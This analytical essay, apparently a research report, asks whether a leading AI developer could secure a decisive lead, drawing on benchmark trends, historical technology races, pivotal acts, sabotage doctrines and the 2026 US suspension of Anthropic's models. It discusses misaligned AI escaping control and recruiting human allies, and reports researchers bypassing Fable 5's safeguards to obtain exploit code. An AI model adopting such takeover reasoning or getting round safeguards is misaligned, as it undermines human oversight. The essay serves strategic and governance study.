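Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, which is above the trend. Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June, and extending the trend from there would give roughly 168 in November. The difference of roughly six points equals about five months of ordinary progress. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could be accelerating progress, but that this is only one data point. A company could also get ahead of the trend by using more compute or releasing a model sooner after training it.

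The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a November 2026 post in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, makes a good case against reading too much into the measured acceleration. The 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI, which then dominated the record. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled and then held steady. Many people credit the later break to coding agents, but nobody offered that explanation for the earlier one, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. If both companies sped up once, by about the same factor, a simpler explanation is that each began training reasoning models at large scale, and Anthropic did so later.

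Epoch's scores broadly fit this account. Anthropic's best score rose at about 13 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. It then rose at about 21 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's best score rose at about 16 points a year from its first reasoning model to GPT-5, and at about 17 from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro. If coding agents had caused a large speed-up in late 2025, OpenAI should have had one too, because it also had capable agents. These rates come from a handful of models and would change with other start and end dates, and part of the difference may be because Anthropic's agents were better at software engineering. A second acceleration at either company without a new training method to explain it would be much better evidence of a feedback loop.

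### Whether AI can do the research itself

A feedback loop requires AI that can take over research from people, and the Epoch experiment tested this directly. It gave each model about the same background a new employee would get, its own workspace, and one attempt per task without help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra roughly tied for first place, but no model reliably met Epoch's standard. The best models were weakest at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. In November, Hong tested six models on Epoch's work, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again none met the standard. Two of them had just set records on the general index but were still not good enough to replace an Epoch researcher.

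Designing experiments and interpreting the results are a large part of what the AI Futures Project calls research taste. The outcomes may differ because the P-Zero Research tasks, on which Opus 5 matched human experts, had checkable answers, while Epoch's are open-ended. AI companies can check many research ideas by running them, which makes P-Zero's kind of test more relevant to their work, but somebody still has to decide which ideas are worth the computing power. Epoch's test is also small, and Epoch's staff study AI instead of training it, so the result is better evidence about research in general than about work inside a frontier laboratory.

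Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assess publicly available models for METR and find that the abilities relevant to speeding up AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The difficulty of measurement makes it harder to tell when a takeoff has begun, because the measurements will be least reliable at about that time.

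In Epoch's tests on the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, the measured gap between models depended heavily on the difficulty setting. In six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning over 90% of their attempts at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra at 98%, so their scores at that setting now hardly differ. At the highest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra 17%, while the other models won almost none. Whether a leader's advantage would be decisive might similarly depend on how hard it was to stop its rivals.

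### What the gaps say about a takeoff

All of these comparisons use release dates, but companies don't release models as soon as they finish them. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the relevant scores earlier with private models, and Epoch makes the same point about its four-month figure. The real lag equals the measured lag plus the time the leader held back its model, minus the time the follower held back its own. If the leader waits six months and the follower releases its model immediately, a measured lag of three months is really nine.

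The comparison between open-weight and closed models therefore probably understates the gap, since closed companies have safety and commercial reasons to keep their best models private. Among closed companies, the error could go either way, but it would probably grow during a takeoff, because a leader whose AI was speeding up its research would have much more to gain from keeping that AI to itself. Public scores would then show a close race until the leader chose to reveal its lead.

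Even if the measured lag of a month or two is accurate, the advantage would not stay small if progress accelerated. In Gan's model, the capability gap grows roughly tenfold during the takeoff, even though the follower copies the leader throughout. The evidence from 2026 comes from a period when the index rose at a fairly constant rate, so it can show how close the developers are at the start of a takeoff. It does not establish how strongly AI speeds up research, which would determine whether the gap then widens.

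A gap in computing power could matter more than a gap in test scores once AI does most of the research, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its chips. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Moonshot's 93-day lag therefore probably makes the Chinese developers look closer than they would be in a takeoff. Gan's follower would catch up almost three times as fast if it had as much compute as the leader.

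The national figures don't measure the balance between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all have access to American data centres. Between companies with similar numbers of chips, the more important lead may be in the share of its research each has already automated. Two companies whose public models score the same could differ widely in that share.

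## Historical cases of technological leads

Countries and companies have held much longer leads in other technologies than any AI developer has today. The useful facts about each case are how long the lead lasted, what ended it, and whether the leader used it to stop others from catching up.

### The American atomic monopoly, 1945–49

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two scientists who helped direct the wartime project, had expected a lead of no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Overestimating a lead gives the leader less reason to act while it can, and the Central Intelligence Agency did overestimate the American lead. It thought the Soviets would need several years longer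 than they did, according to the historian Holloway in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*.

The Soviet bomb project was small until the United States showed that a bomb would work. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee under Lavrentii Beria, and the project became a crash programme. The Soviet Union, a determined rival but devastated by war, then took roughly four years to test its own bomb.

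According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies gave the Soviet Union about 10,000 pages of technical material, and two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviets copied it for their first test. Having a second source gave them confidence that the design wasn't American disinformation, which mattered to people who had reason to expect execution if the test failed. As a precaution, the Western Allies had tried to buy up the world's high-quality uranium ore, but the stolen design made this less effective because the Soviets' poorer ore was good enough for making plutonium.

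Some of the help the Soviet bomb project received was public. Within a week of Hiroshima, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that the Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

Ted Hall, one of the most important atomic spies, was nineteen when he approached the Soviets and told them that their country should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. A monopoly can therefore lead to leaks, because some of the people who build the technology may not trust its owner to be the only one who has it. Still, the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb within a few years without any spies, so better security would have lengthened the American lead without making it permanent.

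### Why the monopoly did not stop the Soviet bomb

The United States first tried to keep other countries from building atomic bombs through an international agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, its representative on the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international agency control uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was in place. According to OSTI's *International Control*, Baruch's main change to an earlier American plan was to insist on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no country could veto in the Security Council.

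The Soviet Union made a counterproposal five days later. In December the Commission backed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Andrei Gromyko, who had presented the counterproposal, later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb. He also said Stalin understood that Truman wouldn't give up his.

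American negotiators also made mistakes. Baruch made the veto a central issue, although critics pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. The planners hoped to make nuclear fuel useless for bombs by "denaturing" it with another isotope, a method that proved unreliable. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have saved the plan, because the two sides' interests and expectations were too far apart. An agreement would have required the Soviets to accept inspections and stop their own work while the Americans still had bombs. A leader in AI that asked its rivals to stop first would face the same distrust.

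The monopoly also gave the United States less bargaining power than one might expect. Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, but the planes were not equipped to carry atomic weapons. Stalin expected nuclear pressure and refused to compromise, fearing that any concession would invite more of it.

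Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. *Historical Trends on Preemption* names Winston Churchill and the philosopher Bertrand Russell among those who voiced the logic of *preventive war*, an attack meant to stop an enemy before it becomes dangerous. Russell's position is disputed. According to Perkins (1994), he demanded war only if the Soviets refused international control, and he hoped the threat would be enough. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* likewise argues that he was trying to prevent a war. His idea is probably the closest historical counterpart to a pivotal act, since it would have used a temporary lead to stop everyone else from building the weapon.

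According to Gentile, the idea of preventive war became widespread in the American military, but officers were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful national ideal. Two of the best-known public calls for it came in 1950, after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews suggested that the country consider a war of aggression for the sake of peace, and the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson for a similar proposal. Truman then silenced official talk of the subject, according to *Time*'s *Background For War*.

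Moral reluctance was only part of the reason the United States did not exploit its early lead in atomic weapons. In May 1949 a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan approved that December assumed that Soviet armies would overrun much of western Europe despite the bombing, and that the Allies would have to fight their way back as they had in 1944. The United States had few bombs, and its air force was still working out how to deliver them.

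Participants in Grace's reading group disagreed about whether the United States could have dominated the world by attacking immediately. One argued that it could have destroyed Soviet cities in the first year and kept building bombs while the Soviets were still disorganized. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941–42, and would probably have responded by seizing the rest of Europe. The 1949 report supports the second view. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's terms, the lag was four years, but disabling the Soviet Union by attack would have taken even longer. Grace added that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that a small group within it would have found domination much harder. The same applies to an AI company, unless its AI can do work that would otherwise require a whole country.

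Even when American forces were strong enough to do more damage, leaders recoiled from the death toll. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale quotes Eisenhower's objection that there weren't enough bulldozers to clear the bodies from the streets, and concludes that an option nobody would be willing to use shouldn't count as a decisive advantage. By that standard the United States never had a decisive advantage, but a misaligned AI with the same weapons and no such scruples might have had one.

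### Gaps in other strategic technologies

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the atomic bomb with five other technologies that the two superpowers competed to develop.

| Technology | First country | Second country | Bostrom's estimate of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission (atomic) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
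| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

Several of these figures depend on what counts as having the technology. The 36-month gap for the hydrogen bomb ends in November 1955, when the Soviets tested a true two-stage weapon. The gap is nine months if it ends in August 1953, the date in the table, when they tested an intermediate design. The one-month gap for human spaceflight compares Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth with Alan Shepard's short flight into space and back. No American reached orbit until ten months after Gagarin. Changing those two entries cuts the median gap from 20 months to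 just under ten. The missile dates are for deployment. The Soviet Union was the first to test an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, so the leader changes if the dates are for testing.

These gaps are Bostrom's evidence that leading projects are usually a few months to a few years apart, but they come from races between two rich states that were both trying hard. Other countries took much longer. Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952, France in 1960, China in 1964 and India in 1974, so five more countries took 29 years to follow the United States. Yudkowsky's guess for the same spread in AI was two years. The bomb was probably harder to copy than AI would be, since enriched uranium and plutonium are much harder to obtain than computer chips.

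Bostrom also mentions technologies that needed no factories, such as public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages. British government cryptographers discovered its main ideas in the early 1970s, and academics published the same ideas in 1976 and 1978 without knowing of the British work. Secrecy protected the British lead from theft but couldn't prevent independent discovery. This case may be a better guide to private algorithmic insights in AI than any in the table, although the lead lasted several years and seems to have brought Britain little advantage.

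### Whether a thirty-year lead would have been enough

Kokotajlo withdrew his model of hoarded ideas, but his judgement that a thirty-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world doesn't depend on it. To make that judgement more precise, he used chess's Elo ratings, in which a 400-point advantage means winning about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the whole world of 1910. As evidence, he noted that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and newer ships soon made those obsolete in turn. In a dogfight between aircraft built thirty years apart, he argued, the newer side would be limited only by its ammunition. He also pointed to colonial conquest, in which small, technologically advanced countries repeatedly defeated much larger empires.

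In the naval examples, each new type of ship was overwhelming against old ships, but the leader's serious rivals soon had new ships too, so nobody got to test the claim against an equal. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship in 1859, and Britain launched a stronger one in 1860. Britain completed the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service three years later. Kokotajlo similarly argues that any great power of 1910 could have taken most of Africa, Asia and South America if the other great powers hadn't stood in the way.

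One objection is that an army depends on the supply chains of its own time. If the German army of 1939 were transported to 1910, the factories there couldn't make its fuel, steel or spare parts in the quality or quantity it needed, and its tanks would advance until they ran out of petrol. The army might instead capture western Europe first and rebuild its industry within a year or two. It is hard to say which would happen, but the objection matters for AI. A leading AI might design weapons that were decades ahead, but it would have to build them with existing factories. It could use a lead in software much faster in a cyberattack.

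The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are the usual example of a small group overcoming millions. Participants in Grace's reading group pointed out that disease, taking rulers hostage and large numbers of local allies also helped the Spaniards. Kokotajlo replied that an AI could recruit human allies in the same way. That seems right, and it means that a technological lead may only need to be large enough to make its owner a useful ally.

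A technological lead can win battles without securing lasting control. Situational Awareness cites the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a 20 to 30 year lead in military technology proving decisive, but Saddam Hussein remained in power for another twelve years. In Afghanistan, the United States fought opponents whose heavy weapons mostly dated from the Soviet war that ended in 1989, and it still left in 2021 with the Taliban back in charge. An AI developer trying to settle the outcome would need to keep rivals from building dangerous AI for years, which is closer to governing Afghanistan than to defeating the Iraqi army.

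### Britain's machines and companies that came first

Britain tried to stop its technology from spreading. In the eighteenth century Parliament made it illegal to recruit skilled workers for foreign industry, and in 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen. The bans failed. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning machine in 1769. By 1784 a German manufacturer was running a mill based on Arkwright's near Düsseldorf, and in 1790 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English mill, was spinning cotton with similar machines in Rhode Island. Parliament lifted the ban on skilled workers emigrating in 1824 and the last restrictions on exporting machinery in 1843.

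Slater reportedly carried the designs in his head, whereas much of the knowledge in the Soviet case travelled on paper. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* argues that a spy can easily pass on a simple, abstract idea but not an experienced researcher's judgement, so stolen documents would help less if that judgement is what separates AI developers. A rival would then have to hire the researchers. Kokotajlo thought AI projects would leak less than Britain did because far more people know a whole economy's methods than an AI project's. That is plausible for a company of a few thousand people, but less so if the company sells its models to millions of customers.

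Britain's lead of fifteen to twenty years in mechanised spinning made it rich, but it could not stop other countries from industrialising. Companies with an early lead often fail to hold off competitors too. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, traced about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of market pioneers failed. Early market leaders entered an average of thirteen years after the pioneer. Procter & Gamble's Pampers, for instance, overtook Chux, a disposable nappy that had been on sale since the 1930s.

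Earlier studies had found that pioneers kept a lasting advantage, partly because the studies' databases left out companies that had gone out of business and because surviving companies tended to remember themselves as having been first. The commercial evidence therefore weakens the idea that coming first is enough to secure a lasting advantage. But ordinary companies can't lawfully disable their competitors, and few products help to develop their successors, so this evidence is of little use in predicting what a leader could do with an AI that sabotaged its rivals.

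### What so few cases can prove

Historical examples of technological leads can suffer from the same selection bias as the early studies of pioneers. People remember Cortés and the atomic bomb for their dramatic results, and they rarely collect the expeditions that failed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the early nuclear period as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how decision-makers formed beliefs and responded to information instead of relying on the outcome. Gavin (2019), in *Nuclear Weapons and American Grand Strategy*, likewise notes that good historians embrace context and uncertainty, which disappoints policymakers who want lessons.

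The outcomes of Bostrom's six races alone can't justify a value near zero for c, the chance that a successful first developer closes the window. In none of the races did the leader stop the second country. But if the races were independent and each leader had tried with a 20% chance of success, all six would still have failed about a quarter of the time. The evidence is even weaker because the same two countries competed in all six races, and in most of them the leader made no serious attempt to stop the other.

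The cases are better evidence about particular mechanisms. They show that a leader may misjudge the length of its lead, that demonstrating a technology can start a race that ends the lead, and that a leader may decline to use an advantage that looks decisive. All three would also apply to an AI developer controlled by people, but much less to a misaligned AI acting on its own.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and nuclear technology. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, while AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being strategically useful. Private companies also do most AI development. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argued that private development could spread military uses quickly and limit the advantage of moving first, but that the advantage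 might be larger if commercial AI proved hard to adapt for military use.

The biggest difference between AI and the atomic bomb is probably that a bomb can't help design the next one. British industrialisation is the closest precedent for a technology that improves itself. Better machine tools helped to make better machines, but people still did the inventing and could take what they knew abroad. No leader on record had technology that did most of its research, so we can't tell from history whether such a lead would last.

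## Strategic analysis: could a leader stop the others?

A leading developer settles the outcome only if it can stop everyone else from deploying dangerous AI and chooses to, or if its AI stops them for its own reasons. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, and it did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Anyone who expects an AI developer to succeed where the United States did not has to explain what advantage its AI would give it that the bomb did not.

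### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky's essay for MIRI sets the most demanding standard by requiring the leader to perform a pivotal act. His usual example is burning all the world's graphics chips. He doesn't recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires. He picked it because he thinks every realistic pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of proposals people can make in public without being dismissed.

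Yudkowsky also argues that no pivotal act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work:

1. Other developers don't want the leader to stop them, and without its AI the leader is no more capable than they are.
2. If the leader's staff could stop the others with a plan of their own, they could do it today without any AI.
3. The AI must therefore be able to do things that its makers couldn't work out how to do.
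4. An AI that can do such things against opposition could also kill everyone, because abilities carry over from one task to another. Nobody can build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones.

Such an AI would be safe only if its makers had designed it well, just as a nuclear core is safe only while its design controls the reaction. They couldn't rehearse burning all the chips, because other people would notice the first failed attempt. The AI would therefore have to learn good behaviour on harmless tasks and keep to it on a dangerous one.

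If Yudkowsky is right, q and c are linked. A developer can raise c, its chance of closing the window, by waiting for a more powerful AI, but a more powerful AI is also more likely to be fatal if it is misaligned. He says he would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task as long as its chance of killing more than a billion people was below 50%. A risk near that limit would be better than the 87% risk from forty independent draws at 5% each, but much worse than the 33% from forty draws at 1%.

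The weakest step is probably the third. An AI can help with a plan that people understand but have too few people to carry out. Engineers know how to check software for security holes, and inspectors know how to track chip shipments, but there aren't enough of them to do it everywhere. AI that is merely as good as an expert could supply the missing labour. Yudkowsky would answer that this doesn't stop a developer who is determined to go ahead, and he mocks the idea of protecting the world by having GPT-4 improve debate on Twitter. But he is looking for a single act that ends the danger. Several partial measures might remove most of the draws, or make each one much less dangerous, even if none closed the window by itself.

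### Bans, defences and market power

An enforced international ban would be the most direct alternative and wouldn't need a superhuman AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary ban would hold. They point out that the abilities that would trigger a halt, such as hacking, are the ones that armed forces want. Without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

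Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the essay series Situational Awareness, calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that takes superintelligence seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could be permanent. He wants the United States and its allies to get far enough ahead that China and others know they can't win. They would then use that lead to offer rivals a deal, in which the rivals accept limits on AI in return for a share of its peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs.

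His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which American military power backed. Its record is mixed, because India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested nuclear weapons since the treaty came into force in 1970. The world has lived with those failures so far, but a ban on AI that could kill everyone might fail if three countries broke it.

Governments could help enforce a ban by tracking advanced chips. Hendrycks and his co-authors want them tracked like uranium, with inventories, shipping records and features that let a chip report its location. They also describe AI inspectors that would examine the code running in a rival's data centre and report only whether it broke the agreement, which would keep the rival's secrets from foreign officials. They admit that this is speculative, and both sides would have to trust the inspector, but it shows how fairly modest AI could make a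 ban easier to enforce. Tracking chips works best against large training projects. It does much less to stop people using a published or stolen model, since running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

The leader could also use its AI to make the world harder to attack. In June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, while everyone else got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. This restricted release gave defenders some of the preparation time that AISI describes.

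Such defence lowers p, the risk of each draw, but not the number of draws. It should work best where a fix is easy to copy, as with software. A leader could patch most of the world's browsers in a week, for example. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a strong advantage in biological terrorism and in attacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, where operators can be slow to replace old equipment.

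The leader might instead try to win the market so completely that nobody else can afford to compete. This could drive out commercial rivals, but a government that sees AI as a matter of survival will pay for a project that loses money. There is a detailed model of how far an economic lead could go.

### When an economic lead feeds on itself

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) distinguishes a *first-mover advantage*, which is a temporary head start, from a *decisive economic advantage*, in which the lead reinforces itself until nothing the follower can realistically do will restore the balance. Whether a lead is decisive depends on this feedback, not on the size of the lead.

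The model compares two economies and follows three gaps between them: how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. Left alone, each gap usually shrinks as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps also widen one another. An economy that uses AI widely learns how to improve it, and better AI is worth using more widely. While hardware is plentiful, this loop outruns the follower's catching up if

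β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

β measures how strongly a gap in use widens the gap in quality, and ρ measures how strongly a gap in quality widens the gap in use. The two λs are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would shrink if left alone. If each gap would halve in five years, both rates are about 0.14 and the right-hand side is about 0.02. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.2, their product is 0.04 and any lead grows, however small.

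Sytsma describes two other ways a lead could reinforce itself. AI might improve AI so well that the quality gap widens even without wider use, as in an intelligence explosion. Or, when hardware is scarce, the leader might spend its extra income on chips and data centres faster than the follower can, so that the shortage protects the leader instead of holding it back.

The follower caught up in only 20–24% of thousands of simulation runs, each using randomly drawn model parameters. Lengthening the head start from three months to two years barely changed that share but made the winning leads larger. With quick investment, the share of runs in which the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years rose from 46% to 62%.

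These percentages are weak evidence of how likely economic dominance is, because they depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters. The range for self-improving AI runs from −0.3 to 0.5, so the simulation assumes some degree of intelligence explosion in about five runs out of eight. There is no evidence for the values of β and ρ, and Sytsma let each fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the gaps would otherwise halve in five years, about 90% of random pairs satisfy the inequality above. A lead can also count as self-reinforcing but remain modest. In the runs where the gap was widening but hadn't reached a hundredfold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after twenty years.

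Of the 2,024 of Sytsma's runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 included an intelligence explosion. Reinvestment in hardware accounted for 80, and the loop between use and quality for only two, because fast growth in use soon runs into a shortage of hardware. Sytsma also tested letting the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and slow its learning once the leader is five times richer. A medium-strength effort prevented the hundredfold gap in about two thirds of the runs without an intelligence explosion and in 6% of the runs with one. Sytsma therefore advises governments to watch how strong the feedback is, for instance how fast AI use and hardware spending are growing, instead of waiting for a particular capability.

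Even a decisive economic advantage wouldn't by itself stop followers from building dangerous AI. Sytsma says explicitly that it doesn't give the leader power to compel anyone. The advantage is also relative, so a follower with 1% of the leader's income might still be richer than it is today, and it would need only enough chips to build one dangerous AI. The leader could, however, pay followers to stop. With a hundred times a follower's income, it could double the follower's income by giving away 1% of its own, a generous price for a halt verified by inspection. But the model runs with an intelligence explosion took about ten years on average to reach such a gap, so this kind of bargain would probably come too late to prevent the most dangerous attempts. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that alignment works.

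### Whether superintelligence would win a war

The military argument covers a period of months or a few years. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls it the "dominance doctrine". On this view, once AI can do AI research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only widen. The leader then uses its AI to design weapons and run industry, until it can disable its opponents' defences quickly and with little loss to itself. It can then stop all other AI programmes by threat or by force, which makes its position permanent. This assumes that the leader stays in control of its AI. People who hold the "extinction doctrine" broadly agree about the speed and the power, and mainly disagree about control, because they expect the AI to escape it.

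Aschenbrenner makes the fullest case that a leader could stop the others. He argues that billions of automated scientists could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, and that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. He thinks such a lead would be enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile missile launchers, drones the size of mice would sabotage weapons on the ground, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile that was still launched. If the intelligence explosion were fast, he thinks a lead of only months could be enough, through hacking that shut down a rival's armed forces, small drone swarms aimed at its leaders, or new biological weapons.

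Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish *subnuclear dominance* from a *strategic monopoly*. A state with subnuclear dominance could wreck a rival's infrastructure with a cyberweapon or overwhelm it with drones, but the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A strategic monopoly would leave the rival unable to retaliate. A leader with subnuclear dominance could probably stop a developer in a country without nuclear weapons. Forcing China, Russia or the United States to shut down an AI programme for good would require something much closer to a strategic monopoly.

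Before attacking a nuclear-armed rival, a government that cares about its own cities would need to be nearly certain that no warhead would get through, which is a very high bar. Suppose the rival can launch 200 warheads, and the leader's surprise attack has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance of destroying them all is about 13%, and on average two survive. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.95% per warhead. Missile defence might stop the survivors, and the attacks might not be independent, since one intrusion into the rival's command network could disable everything at once. But the leader couldn't test the full attack beforehand, and a rival that saw the danger coming could build more weapons, disperse them, or prepare to launch at the first warning.

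Another problem is the time it takes to build things. Factories would have to make enough sensors to cover an ocean, thousands of interceptors and millions of drones. For comparison, Sytsma cites estimates of two and a half to six and a half years to build a chip plant, and a little over one year to five and a half years for a data centre. Robots could speed this up, but existing factories would have to make the first robots. The leading companies' public leads have typically lasted about three months. A leader with only that long to act would be limited to software, persuasion and small amounts of equipment, as in Aschenbrenner's version for a lead of months. Hacking alone could do enormous damage, but it seems unlikely to stop a large country from disconnecting its systems and rebuilding unless the leader could repeat the attack for years.

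Theft would shorten the time further. Aschenbrenner warns that a rival that stole the leader's automated researcher could run its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first if it took fewer precautions.

Other countries could also unite against the leader, especially if it had announced that it meant to dominate them. They may control things it needs. Taiwan, for instance, is central to producing advanced chips, and no country makes those chips entirely by itself. Aschenbrenner's answer is to make the leader an alliance of democracies. A wide alliance would be harder to resist and have more to offer, but it would also have more members who could leak its secrets or object to a pivotal act.

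### Sabotage of the leader

Rivals can act before the leader is strong enough to attack them. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that a state approaching superintelligence threatens the others whether it loses control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keeps control, which would let it dominate everyone else. In both cases, they say, the safest response is to disable the project before it finishes. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

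A rival could start with spying and then move to hidden sabotage. Hackers or insiders could corrupt training data so that the finished model performed poorly, much as the Stuxnet malware quietly damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, the rival could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, then fire missiles at it, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors believe the great powers are already in this position, because attack is much easier than defence. No data centre above ground is safe from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise a project's cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

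If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, a state that openly set out to stop its rivals by force would probably never get the chance. Their example is a proposal for an American "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence, which satellites would easily spot and which they expect would end in extreme escalation. But deterrence might also mean that fewer of the most dangerous systems get built, because every great power would be able to build them but afraid to. Hendrycks and his co-authors don't expect this to last for decades. They want governments to use the time to agree on inspections, and to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, whom such threats wouldn't deter.

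The standoff depends on each side being able to see what the other is doing and interfere with it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats both as abilities that governments could improve, and adds that states have often sabotaged one another's military technology. Seeing may be harder than interfering, because a software intelligence explosion could happen inside existing data centres without using more electricity. In Gan's model, the leader covers the second half of the climb in about three months. A rival would have to notice, become convinced and act within that time. It would be too late if it waited for proof, but without proof it might bomb an ordinary commercial project.

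Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify another weakness. If leading AI projects became very hard to hack, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, a situation the two consider dangerously unstable. A leading AI is likely to excel early at hacking and computer security, so hidden sabotage would probably fail first against a leader that was far ahead. Sabotage also destroys machines more easily than knowledge. A company that lost a data centre could restart from copies of its model elsewhere, so a rival would have to keep attacking to gain more than a delay.

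### The leader's own government

The analysis so far has assumed that the leader, whether a state or a company, can act freely. A leading company may have little freedom, as the American government showed in June 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the government sent it a letter that used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those working for Anthropic, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

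The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could write the same exploit. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic also promised officials expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

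Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners it had vetted. An executive order from earlier in June had set up voluntary testing, and according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, it explicitly did not authorise mandatory licensing. Yet two think tanks from different sides of American politics concluded that the government was licensing models in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument while Fable 5 was still offline. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) made the same argument after the administration reportedly finished its testing framework in August without publishing it.

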